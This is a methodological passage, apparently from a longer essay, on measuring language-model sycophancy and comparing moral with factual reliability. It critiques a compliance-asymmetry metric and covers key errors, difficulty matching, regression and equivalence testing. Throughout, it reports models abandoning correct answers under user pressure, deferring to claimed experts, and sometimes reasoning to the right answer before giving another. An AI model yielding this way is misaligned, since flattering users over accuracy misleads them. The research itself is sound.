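Before any nudge, the models got 50.3% of the moral questions right, about what they would have scored by guessing at random between two answers. This alone could explain a moral *A* of 1.

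Suppose a model has chosen option A, and a note then endorses option B. A switch to B counts towards HCR if the key marks A as correct, and towards BCR if it marks B as correct. The model's input is the same in both cases and doesn't include the key. HCR and BCR can therefore differ only if the model's answers that the key marks as correct are more or less resistant to such notes than those it marks as wrong.

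Let *s* be the chance that the model switches on a given question when a note endorses the other option. Then

HCR = average of *s* over the questions it first got right,

BCR = average of *s* over the questions it first got wrong.

If being right is unrelated to *s*, both averages equal the average over all questions, so HCR = BCR and *A* = 1. This holds in any domain. For example, *A* would be 1 for questions about capital cities if someone had made the answer key by tossing coins.

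A hypothetical model shows how *A* then grows with accuracy. It has learned some answers and guesses the rest. When a note contradicts its answers, it changes 10% of the learned ones and 45% of the guesses.

| Share of answers known | Accuracy | HCR | BCR | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 70% | 25% | 45% | 1.8 |
| 70% | 85% | 16% | 45% | 2.8 |

The invented model's wrong answers are all guesses, so its BCR is always 45%. Its right answers are a mixture of knowledge and lucky guesses, and HCR falls as the share of knowledge rises. *A* therefore nearly triples across the rows, even though the model responds to notes in the same way in each one. Kim and Flanigan found that factual *A* rose with factual accuracy across their models, and took this to mean that more capable models filter pressure better. The invented model produces the same pattern without filtering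 pressure.

Their table partly supports this explanation. The two models closest to chance on factual questions, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, also have a factual *A* close to 1 (1.05 and 0.97). But the two Qwen models had a factual *A* below 1 even though they got 71% and 73% of the factual questions right, which can't happen in the invented model. They must have been less likely to change some wrong answers than right ones. That is possible on TruthfulQA, since a model may have learned a popular misconception from its training data.

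Chance accuracy also doesn't guarantee an *A* of 1. A model could hold firmly to right answers on half the questions and loosely to wrong answers on the other half. But it would have to be systematically mistaken to get the whole second half wrong, because guessing would get some of those questions right.

Results from Feng and colleagues suggest that even an *A* well above 1 doesn't necessarily show that a model recognises good advice. On their factual questions, they always suggested an option that was neither the model's own answer nor the right one, so a model that started out wrong and followed the suggestion only swapped one mistake for another. All six models, when answering directly, still followed the suggestion more often if they had started out wrong. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it in 25% of the cases where it had started out wrong and 8%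 of those where it had started out right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73% and 51%. The ratio of the two rates averaged about 2 across the six models, higher than Kim and Flanigan's factual *A*, even though no suggestion was correct.

### Why the moral accuracy was so low

The models agreed with one another on the moral questions more often than they would have by guessing. Kim and Flanigan repeated their analysis on questions to which at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer. Their trial counts imply that 1,349 of the 2,000 moral questions (67%) met this condition. If the models had guessed at random between two answers, only about 18% would have met it.

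The models' answers to these questions nevertheless matched the moral key in only 12,390 of 24,282 trials (51%), compared with 78% for the factual questions that met the same condition. Something other than the correct answer was making the models agree about the moral questions.

The models may have tended to choose the same letter whenever a question was unclear. Each letter was correct half the time, so this tendency would produce high agreement and chance accuracy. Alternatively, the options may have stopped matching the key when Kim and Flanigan reformatted the questions. The models are unlikely to have shared a coherent but mistaken moral outlook, since that would hardly produce a match rate so close to 50%.

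Such errors were possible because the parts of ETHICS differ in form. According to *Prompt and Prejudice* (2024), a commonsense item requires a judgement about an act, while a virtue item requires a judgement about whether a character trait matches a scenario. A justice item might be the claim that someone deserves to become a policeman because he wants a gun. A choice between A and B makes sense only if the prompt explains what A and B mean for each form.

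The original labels are a less likely cause, at least for the short commonsense items, because American and Indian workers rarely disagreed on them. Similar models have also scored far higher on similar questions. On the commonsense part of *JETHICS*, the Japanese benchmark, GPT-4o got 94.3% right and GPT-4o-mini 91.4%. Those tests were in Japanese and included eight worked examples in the prompt, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain a drop to 48.6% and 47.9%.

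Sauter and Schirmer tested a model on the original ETHICS without worked examples. It scored 70.8% on commonsense morality and 86.8% on virtue, but 49.7% on deontology and 50.1% on justice. The deontology and justice scores stayed the same when they altered the model's internal activations to change its moral outlook, which suggests that it was giving one fixed answer to every question in those parts. So chance scores on ETHICS can come from a problem with the format. But that model would still have averaged 64% over the four parts that Kim and Flanigan used. To average 50%, a model has to score at chance on commonsense morality and virtue as well, or below chance on at least one part.

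A faulty answer key would also undermine Kim and Flanigan's analysis of the models' reasoning. GPT-4o-mini sorted 500 written explanations from cases in which a model had given in to a misleading nudge. In 35% of the factual cases and 16% of the moral cases, the model had reasoned its way to the right answer and then given the other one. Kim and Flanigan infer that nudges corrupt moral reasoning itself. But without a reliable key, nobody can count how often the reasoning reached the right answer.

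### What the checks on confidence and agreement leave open

Kim and Flanigan considered whether models might simply be less confident on moral questions. They measured confidence as the probability that a model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. These probabilities were available for seven of the nine models.

| Confidence in first answer | HCR, factual | HCR, moral |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 57.7% | 19.6% |
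| 50–70% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 70–90% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 90% | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Models changed high-confidence answers about twice as often on moral questions as on factual ones, so low confidence in the chosen letter can't explain all the yielding on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan call this check exploratory, and the difference was not significant when they compared results model by model (*p* = 0.078).

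The same figures give reason to doubt that the confidence scores measure how firmly a model holds its answer. On factual questions, models yield steadily less as their confidence rises, as one would expect if the scores did measure this. On moral questions, however, they yield least when their confidence is lowest. A model that habitually chooses A may give that letter a probability of 95% without having any firm view of the case.

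The agreement check was meant to rule out ambiguous questions by looking only at those where at least seven models agreed. On these questions, *A* was 1.77 in the factual set and 0.94 in the moral set, and HCR was still higher in the moral set (34.3% against 28.2%). This makes it less likely that disagreement between models explains the result. But the check doesn't fix the problems with the answer key, and with a match rate of 51%, we would still expect an *A* near 1 from the arithmetic.

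One can also compare the domains by how often a model gives up its first answer when a nudge contradicts it, whether or not the key marks that answer right. This rate is the sum of HCR weighted by the share of right answers and BCR weighted by the share of wrong ones. It averages 34% for factual questions and 37% for moral ones across the nine models. Without Llama 3.2 1B, which gave up 69% of its factual answers and 12% of its moral ones, the averages are 29% and 40%.

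This is some evidence that most of these models were easier to sway on the moral questions, regardless of the direction of the nudge. It doesn't show that the moral content was the cause, because badly formatted options would also make a model easier to sway.

### A test that would settle it

The easiest check is for Kim and Flanigan to replace the factual key with random answers and recalculate *A* from the data they already have. *A* should come out at about 1 in every model, which would show how little a moral *A* of 1 means when the key is no better than random.

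To test whether the domains really differ, an investigator has to match factual and moral questions on starting accuracy, separately for each model. The moral questions need a broadly accepted answer key, and the models should answer them in the final A/B format before the experiment begins, to reveal any formatting faults. The investigator could then choose question sets on which GPT-4o, for example, starts at 75% accuracy in both domains. If its factual *A* were 1.6 and its moral *A* stayed at 1, the result would support Kim and Flanigan. If both were about 1.6, their original result would probably be due to the moral questions they used.

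A model can be equally accurate on the moral and factual questions without holding its answers equally firmly. It might know some answers in one set and guess the rest, but be moderately sure of its answers in the other. The investigator should therefore ask each question several times without social pressure and also match the sets on how often the model repeats its first answer. The same runs show how many answers change by chance.

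Questions with more than two options allow a further test. When a model starts out wrong, the investigator can nudge it towards the right answer in some runs and towards another wrong answer in others. A model that distinguishes good advice from bad will follow the correct suggestion more often than the incorrect one. Two-option questions don't allow this comparison, because the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one.

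### Comparisons that control for uncertainty

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters to match moral and factual questions by how firmly the model holds its answers. The researchers asked seven models medical, economics and business questions, 50 or 100 times each, to measure how much the answers varied. They then suggested a wrong answer and offered the model the chance to switch. On the economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time when their repeated answers had all agreed and 37.6% when they had not. In the other three question sets, uncertainty raised the rate by 11 to 14 percentage points. All the questions were factual, but if models are less certain about moral questions, the same effect would make them look more sycophantic about morality.

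Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the uncertainty of 11 recent models on moral and factual questions. The moral questions were 240 first-person stories from ETHICS, and the factual questions were arithmetic puzzles in which a model tracks two counters through several rounds. In each test, the model saw its own earlier answer followed by a line from the user, such as a fairly confident statement that the opposite was true. For the control run, they deleted only that line.

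The user's opinion changed moral verdicts about 40 points more often on stories over which a model was nearly evenly split than on stories where all of its 21 earlier answers had agreed. Huang and Zhang then compared the domains using only questions on which a model was similarly unsure. The user's opinion had a larger effect on moral answers than on arithmetic answers, by 61 points for GPT-5 mini and 65 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 was swayed more on arithmetic, by 68 to 75 points almost regardless of how sure it was, compared with an average of 13 points on the moral stories. Which domain is more vulnerable therefore seems to depend on the model.

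This comparison is better controlled than Kim and Flanigan's, but narrower. Only six models took the arithmetic test, and tracking counters is a small part of factual knowledge. Few moral stories left the models unsure (ten for Claude Sonnet 5). The results also depended on how the pressure was worded. The models that changed their answers most easily when a user gave a contrary opinion were not the ones that did so most easily when a user merely disputed the answer, so a comparison between domains has to use the same wording in both.

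For the arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang could also check whether the models changed their answers for the better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones because it redid the calculation. Under most kinds of pressure, 70% to 91% of its replies showed working, compared with 15% without pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in without recalculating, and when faced with a contrary opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Giving up wrong factual answers while keeping right ones therefore depended on checking them. Huang and Zhang did not treat the ETHICS labels as moral truth, so they have no matching result for moral questions.

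In a companion paper, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined which answers models change under pressure. They used 240 moral stories from ETHICS and 240 factual claims from TruthfulQA, and wrote the model's first verdict themselves. How a model answered without pressure explained a median of 71% of the variation in the effect of pressure between moral stories, and 45% between factual claims. Much apparent moral sycophancy may therefore reflect verdicts that were already unstable, though these results come from open models given verdicts they hadn't generated.

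### Comparisons between unlike sets of questions

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) claim to have found a pattern specific to moral judgement. Eight models placed their answers to 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then read an argument for a different position. They often moved towards a position two points from their own but hardly ever adopted one four or more points away. Wang and Koch repeated the test on factual questions with four models and found that distance had no similar effect in three of them. Qwen 3.7 Max didn't move at all.

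The factual test used only 17 questions, so it could easily have missed an effect, as the researchers acknowledge. They had also dropped any question on which a model gave the correct side a probability below 70%. The models therefore faced factual questions they could already answer, and moral dilemmas chosen because people can defend either side. The scale also suits the moral questions better, because someone may reasonably take a middle position on breaking a promise to prevent harm, but not on whether Paris is the capital of France. Estimates, such as the share of the world's population that lives in cities, would make a fairer comparison, because an estimate can be slightly or badly wrong.

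Their other experiments, which used only moral dilemmas, show how much the supposed source of a view matters. When GPT-4o was told that it had previously given an answer it had not preferred, it adopted that answer 91% of the time. The rate fell to 44% when the answer was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. Newer models were much less affected. In a simulated group discussion, most of the more capable models kept their view when two of the three other participants disagreed, and some changed it only when all three did.

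Feng and colleagues also compared 3,096 questions that had a correct answer with 3,076 that had none. All six models went along with a suggestion markedly more often on the questions without a correct answer. But fewer than half of these were everyday moral dilemmas. The rest were critiques of texts and questions about social attitudes, so the result concerns subjective questions in general. Models may also be less sure of their answers to such questions, and the comparison did not match the two sets on confidence.

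Combining separate benchmarks makes the comparison even less reliable. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on the same three open models. The fully trained models abandoned 43% to 68% of their correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, agreed with 92% to 94% of users' opinions, and gave sycophantic replies to 74% to 87% of requests for personal advice and similar prompts. These figures don't show that models are more sycophantic about values than about facts, because choosing at random between two stances would agree with the user half the time, and the advice test counts emotional validation as sycophantic even if the model never changes a verdict. Yang and colleagues used the tests to follow each model through its training, where differences between the tests matter less.

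### When yielding is reasonable

All these experiments treat the nudge as mere pressure, but an honest report of what experts think is also evidence. Suppose a system has probability *p* of being right on a two-option question, an adviser who disagrees has probability *r*, and their errors are independent. Then

probability that the adviser is right = *r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)].

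If the system is 60% sure and the adviser is right 80% of the time, the adviser has a 73% chance of being right, and the system should switch. If the system is 95% sure, that chance falls to 17%. In general, the system should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Giving in more often when unsure can therefore be good judgement, on moral questions as well as factual ones.

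Kim and Flanigan made their experts right exactly half the time, so the expert notes carried no information overall. A model that read only one note at a time could not detect this. If it had no firm answer and deferred to experts, it would follow helpful and misleading notes equally often, and its *A* would be 1.

Another problem is that the majority nudges are better evidence on one benchmark than on the other. The labels for the commonsense questions in ETHICS record what ordinary people consider wrong, so a report that nearly everyone chose one option would, if true, be excellent evidence about the answer key. TruthfulQA collects popular misconceptions, so the same report would be much weaker evidence there and might even count against the option. A model that followed the majority on ETHICS but not on TruthfulQA would be using the nudges sensibly.

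Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, accept that deferring to users may make sense on contestable questions. They tested 14 models on some 42,000 factual questions, each with one verifiable answer. Users' claims of expertise and pressure on the model made little difference, and Seo and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger effects partly because their questions were open to dispute. An investigator who compared settled facts with disputed moral questions might therefore find that claims of expertise sway a model more on the moral questions because those questions are disputed, rather than because they are moral.

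There are still reasons to be more careful about deferring on moral questions. The formula requires an estimate of *r*, which is harder to get for a moral adviser. Sreenivasan's host knew that Gina was a good judge of generosity, but a note about "leading experts" gives a model no such knowledge. On a question such as assisted suicide, the model can often report that others disagree without changing its own verdict.

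Deferring is easiest to defend when the user supplies a relevant fact. If a system has said that a father shouldn't read his daughter's messages, it has good reason to reconsider when he replies that a stranger has been threatening her, but not when he only says that he is disappointed with the answer. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of sycophancy, under which a model should ignore pressure but respond to evidence.

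An investigator can test both requirements in each domain by following the first answer with either a complaint or a new fact. In the factual set, a climber might complain that 84 °C sounds too low for boiling water, or mention that he has come down from the summit of Mont Blanc to Chamonix. A reliable system would keep its answer after a complaint in either domain. It would give a higher boiling point when told about Chamonix, and reconsider the father's case when told about the threats.

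## Calculating and reporting the difference

Even after an investigator has collected the answers to both sets of questions, the gap they report can differ greatly from the gap in the raw scores. Suppose a system answers 1,000 factual and 1,000 moral questions, each with two options. It has to give a bare verdict on every question, and raters judge errors in the two sets equally harmful, so the sets match in channel and stakes. The system's answers agree with the key on 86% of the factual questions and 72% of the moral ones, a raw gap of 14 points.

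### From 14 points to 1.4

Reviewers have rechecked the keys and estimate that 3% of the factual answers and 12% of the moral ones are wrong. The correction that assumes independent errors gives

factual accuracy = (0.86 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.06) = 88.3%,

moral accuracy = (0.72 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.24) = 78.9%.

The gap falls to 9.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. That interval includes the random variation from sampling questions, but it is calculated as if both error rates were known exactly. If the 12% error rate came from a panel that re-examined 200 moral answers and rejected 24, the interval would widen to about 4 to 15.

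The sets also differ in difficulty. The investigator sorts the questions into three levels by how many lay people answered them correctly.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of factual questions | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of moral questions | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Corrected factual accuracy | 96% | 88% | 69.5% | 88.3% |
| Corrected moral accuracy | 95% | 86% | 68.2% | 78.9% |
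| Gap in points | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 9.4 |

The overall gap is far larger than the gap at any difficulty level, because half the factual questions are easy and half the moral ones are hard. Weighting the three levels equally gives 84.5% for the factual questions and 83.1% for the moral ones, so the matched gap is 1.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 6.

The shares of the original 14-point difference attributed to key errors and to difficulty depend on the order of the steps. An investigator who corrected the key first would attribute 4.6 points to key errors and 8 to difficulty, while one who matched difficulty first would attribute 5.9 to key errors and 6.7 to difficulty. The remaining 1.4 points are the same either way.

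### What the steps assumed

Weighting the levels by either set's own mix, instead of equally, would change the result by less than 0.1 points, because the gap is similar at every level. If the system did equally well on easy questions in both domains but 10 points worse on hard moral questions than on hard factual ones, the weights would matter a great deal, and the investigator should report the levels separately.

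Sorting questions by how well lay people answer them assumes that those people are as good at moral questions as at factual ones. The question writers' difficulty labels would be a poor substitute. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes results from 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The writers' labels for these questions were only weakly related to how hard they were for the models. Three difficulty levels are also coarse, so the hard moral questions could still be harder than the hard factual ones.

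The correction for errors in the answer key is the least secure step because it relies on the assumption that the system rarely repeats those errors. If the system repeated half of the moral key's errors, its true moral accuracy would be 72%, and the gap before matching difficulty would be 16.3 points, which is larger than the raw gap.

The matched gap was also calculated using the same error rate for the moral key at every difficulty level, but the key is probably wrong more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose it is wrong on 3% of the easy questions, 8% of the medium ones and 18% of the hard ones, which is still 12% overall. The same raw scores then give a matched gap of 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

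The overall error rate matters even more. The next table keeps the factual key's error rate at 3% and spreads the moral key's errors evenly over the levels.

| Moral key wrong | Corrected moral accuracy | Gap before matching difficulty | Matched gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74.4% | 13.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 12% | 78.9% | 9.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 20% | 86.7% | 1.6 points | −7.4 points |

At a 5% error rate, the system is less reliable on moral questions, with a 95% interval for the matched gap of about 2.5 to 10.7 points. At 20%, it seems to be more reliable on them, but the corrected accuracy on easy moral questions is 107%, which is impossible. Error rates of 4%, 14% and 30% on easy, medium and hard questions also average 20%, but they give a possible result, with a matched gap of −2.1 points.

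Readers who disagree about whether to trust the answer key for the moral questions can draw opposite conclusions from the same 2,000 answers. Collecting more answers wouldn't settle their disagreement, but rechecking more of the key might narrow it.

### A regression for real data

A real study usually has several models, more than one channel and different levels of stakes. Splitting the data into a separate table for every combination would leave few questions in each, so the investigator fits one regression to all the answers. Because each answer is right or wrong, a logistic regression is suitable. It predicts the log odds of a right answer, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of being right. With two channels and two levels of stakes, the model is

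log odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × moral + *b*₂ × reasons + *b*₃ × high stakes + *b*₄ × moral × reasons + *b*₅ × moral × high stakes + *b*₆ × difficulty + question effect + scenario effect + model effect.

"Moral" is 1 for a moral question and 0 for a factual one, "reasons" is 1 when the system gives reasons and 0 when it gives a bare verdict, and "high stakes" is 1 when the stakes are high and 0 when they are low. The coefficient *b*₁ is the difference between the domains for bare verdicts at low stakes. The interaction *b*₄ measures how much that difference changes when the system gives reasons, and *b*₅ measures how much it changes when the stakes are high. If the gap were 1 point for bare verdicts and 7 points for reasoned answers, a regression without *b*₄ would estimate a single gap between 1 and 7, which would be wrong for both kinds of answer. With enough data, the investigator can also add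 the interaction of reasons with high stakes and the three-way interaction with domain.

The last three terms are random effects. They account for questions, scenarios and models whose results are better or worse than the other terms predict. The model effect should have two parts, one for general ability and one for moral questions, so that the gap can differ between models. Three or four models are too few to estimate how models in general vary, so in that case it is better to estimate a separate gap for each.

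The question effect prevents the analysis from treating answers to the same question as independent. If nine models answer the same 1,000 moral questions, the investigator has 9,000 answers to only 1,000 questions. If those questions happen to be unusually hard, all nine models will do badly on them. Treating the answers as independent could make the standard error up to three times too small. Asking one model the same question many times creates the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, cites earlier work by Miller in which correct standard errors could be more than three times the usual ones.

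Questions about the same scenario need similar treatment. Ten questions about one patient share the same notes, and a model that misreads the notes may get all ten wrong. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated groups of related questions. Standard errors that allowed for the grouping were on average 1.4 to 2.1 times those that ignored it, depending on how strongly the questions in a group were related. If the same were true of the invented data set, the 95% interval for its matched gap, now −3 to 6 points, would widen to −5 to 8 points at the lower multiple and −8 to 11 at the higher. An investigator can reduce this problem by writing both a moral and a factual question about each scenario, since anything that makes the scenario hard then affects both.

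Mandujano Reyes also shows how easily such a regression can be misspecified. His first analysis of six models on 1,497 exam questions included an effect for each question's subject but none for the question itself. It gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models, and adding the question effect lowered it to 1.30. The question effect helped because the models answered the same questions. It cannot reduce the standard error of the gap between domains in the same way, because no question belongs to both.

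The regression as written predicts agreement with the key, so the investigator should model the probability of agreement as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, where *e* is the key's error rate and *p* is the probability of being right. The investigator has to estimate *e* by rechecking the key, because the same data can't supply it, and should repeat the analysis for several values of *e*. The investigator then needs to convert the coefficients back into percentage points, because a gap that is larger in log odds can be smaller in percentage points. In the invented data, the gap on easy questions is 1 point and 0.23 in log odds, while the gap on hard questions is 1.3 points but only 0.06 in log odds.

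A study of nine models in three channels produces 27 gaps. Even if none were real, one or two would probably be significant at the 5% level. In the exam data, 5 of the 15 differences between pairs of models were significant before Mandujano Reyes corrected for the number of tests, and 3 were significant afterwards. The investigator should choose one main comparison in advance and correct the others for the number of tests.

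### Testing for equivalence

The 95% interval for the matched gap includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant. The interval also includes a gap of 5 points, so this result doesn't show that the system is equally reliable on moral and factual questions.

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and found that almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. A study cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but it can show that the difference is too small to matter. The investigator chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to rule out a difference that large. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence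 interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, which the table illustrates with a margin of 5 points. The second and fourth rows come from the invented data set, and the others are also invented.

| Estimated gap | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.6 to 2.6 | −1.0 to 3.0 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
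| 9.4 | 5.7 to 13.0 | 5.0 to 13.7 | Different, not equivalent |
| 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | Different, but too little to matter |
| 1.4 | −2.4 to 5.2 | −3.1 to 6.0 | Undetermined |

The matched gap narrowly fails the equivalence test. It would have passed easily with a margin of 7 points, so an investigator who set the margin after seeing the data could decide the test's result.

Published margins vary. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on English and Korean puzzles and uses a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed, although a separate test on matched puzzles had detected differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the differences between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test at 3 and 7. Neither margin automatically suits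 moral advice. A hospital might tolerate 3 extra errors per 100 in advice about rotas but not in advice about consent.

A narrow margin requires many questions. If the true gap is zero, Lakens's formula for an 80% chance of showing equivalence becomes

questions per domain = *V* × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*²,

where *m* is the margin as a proportion and *V* is the squared standard error of the gap multiplied by the number of questions per domain. In the invented data, *V* is about 0.53. A 5-point margin therefore needs about 1,800 questions per domain and a 3-point margin about 5,000. A true gap of 1.4 points would raise the first figure to about 2,600. If related scenarios double the standard error, all these figures quadruple.

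*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has tables with much smaller required sample sizes for comparing a model with a compressed version of itself (one stored at lower precision to save memory). Part of the reduction is justified because both versions answer the same questions. But Singh's formula uses 0.842 where Lakens has 1.282, so the test has only a 60% chance of showing equivalence when there is no true difference, instead of the intended 80%.

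### Why averaged ratios mislead

Some studies report a ratio for each model and then average the ratios. Suppose one model follows 20% of helpful nudges and 5% of misleading ones, and another does the reverse. The two differences cancel out, but the ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125, as if models followed helpful nudges more than twice as often as misleading ones. Dividing the other way round also gives 2.125, as if the opposite were true.

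Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, GPT-4o's compliance asymmetry on factual questions was 3.26. It would have been 3.87 if the share of misleading factual nudges GPT-4o followed had been one percentage point lower, and 2.82 if the share had been one point higher. Without GPT-4o, the published factual average falls from 1.58 to 1.38, and the median of all nine models is 1.32.

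The nine models are a small, non-random sample. Four belong to the Llama family, so the average partly describes one developer's models. Showing each model's gap in percentage points is better. An investigator who needs an average ratio can average the ratios' logarithms and convert back, which gives 1 for the two invented models and about 1.41 for the published factual figures.

### What to report

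*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Its main concern was construct validity, or whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The definition behind a moral benchmark can be contested too, since people dispute what counts as a moral question, and a low score may reflect trouble with a long text or an unusual answer format. The paper recommends testing skills such as reading long texts and following answer formats separately.

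NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, covers how to run automated evaluations and what to record, but not how to interpret the results. It advises evaluators to adjust prompts on questions excluded from the final score. An investigator comparing the two domains should also spend the same effort on prompts for both, or the neglected domain will look worse. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide that includes a section on analysis and reporting.

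For a comparison of moral and factual reliability, a report should include:

- the rule for classifying questions as moral, factual or mixed, the source of the questions, and how many the investigator dropped at each stage
- who wrote each key, how often they agreed before discussion, and a range for the share of wrong answers
- who was in the reference group, how they scored on both sets, and how the investigator used their scores to match difficulty
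- the exact model version, the company that served it, the dates, and the settings for reasoning and temperature
- the full prompts, the channel, the number of options, the scoring rule, and the method for extracting answers from replies
- separate counts of right answers, wrong answers, hedges, refusals and format failures in each domain
- the raw gap and the gap after each correction, with intervals, for every model
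- the main analysis and the equivalence margin, with evidence that the investigator fixed both beforehand
- the answer to every question, or an explanation of why some have to stay private.

Few published claims of equivalence come close to this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with the individual answers it was based on.

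The method for extracting answers can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. Singh scored one model's replies to school mathematics problems, then rescored the same replies with a different extraction rule, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Warning signs

Some patterns suggest that a gap comes from the test rather than the system. The investigator should look for them before interpreting any result.

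| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at chance on one set | The options no longer match the key, or the model always picks one letter | Ask very easy questions in the same format, and count how often each letter appears |
| Models agree with one another but not with the key | A faulty key, a shared preference for one letter, or a shared misconception | Have people who haven't seen the key answer a sample |
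| Many more abstentions in one domain | Different prompts or scoring rules, or training to avoid some topics | Sort the replies by type, then run both sets again with abstention ruled out |
| The gap vanishes when the format changes | The format was harder for one set, or software misread the replies | Run both sets in both formats and read a sample of replies |
| Corrected accuracy above 100% | The system shares the key's mistakes, or the estimated error rate is too high | Recheck the key on questions where the system agrees with it |
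| The gap changes sign within the plausible range of key errors | The key is too uncertain for the comparison | Recheck more of the key, and report the whole range |
| One model accounts for most of the average gap | A ratio with a small denominator, or a fault in that model's run | Show every model and recalculate without that one |

When the first two signs both appear, as they did on the moral questions in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, the investigator should suspect a problem with the answer options or answer key before suspecting the models' moral judgement.

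If a gap disappears in a new format, it is still real for users who will only encounter the system in the original format, but it isn't evidence that the system has particular trouble with morality.

### What a matched gap supports

An accurate conclusion from the invented data set is that, if 12% of the moral key is wrong and the errors are independent and evenly spread, this version of the system scored 1.4 points lower on the moral questions than on factual questions of similar difficulty, with a 90% interval of −2.4 to 5.2. The result doesn't establish a difference or rule out one of 5 points.

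NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. The intervals above are for generalized accuracy, and they are valid only if the 2,000 questions resemble a random sample from that wider range. A moral set without disputed questions is not such a sample, so a gap measured on it is weak evidence about the gap on disputed questions, such as those about assisted suicide.

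The conclusion also depends on the answer key. If readers reject the moral views of the reviewers who rechecked the key, they have no reason to accept the correction for its errors.

The result also may not carry over to the next version of the model. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. NAAIMES warns that companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. An investigator should therefore repeat the comparison after an update or a change of provider, even if the overall scores haven't changed.
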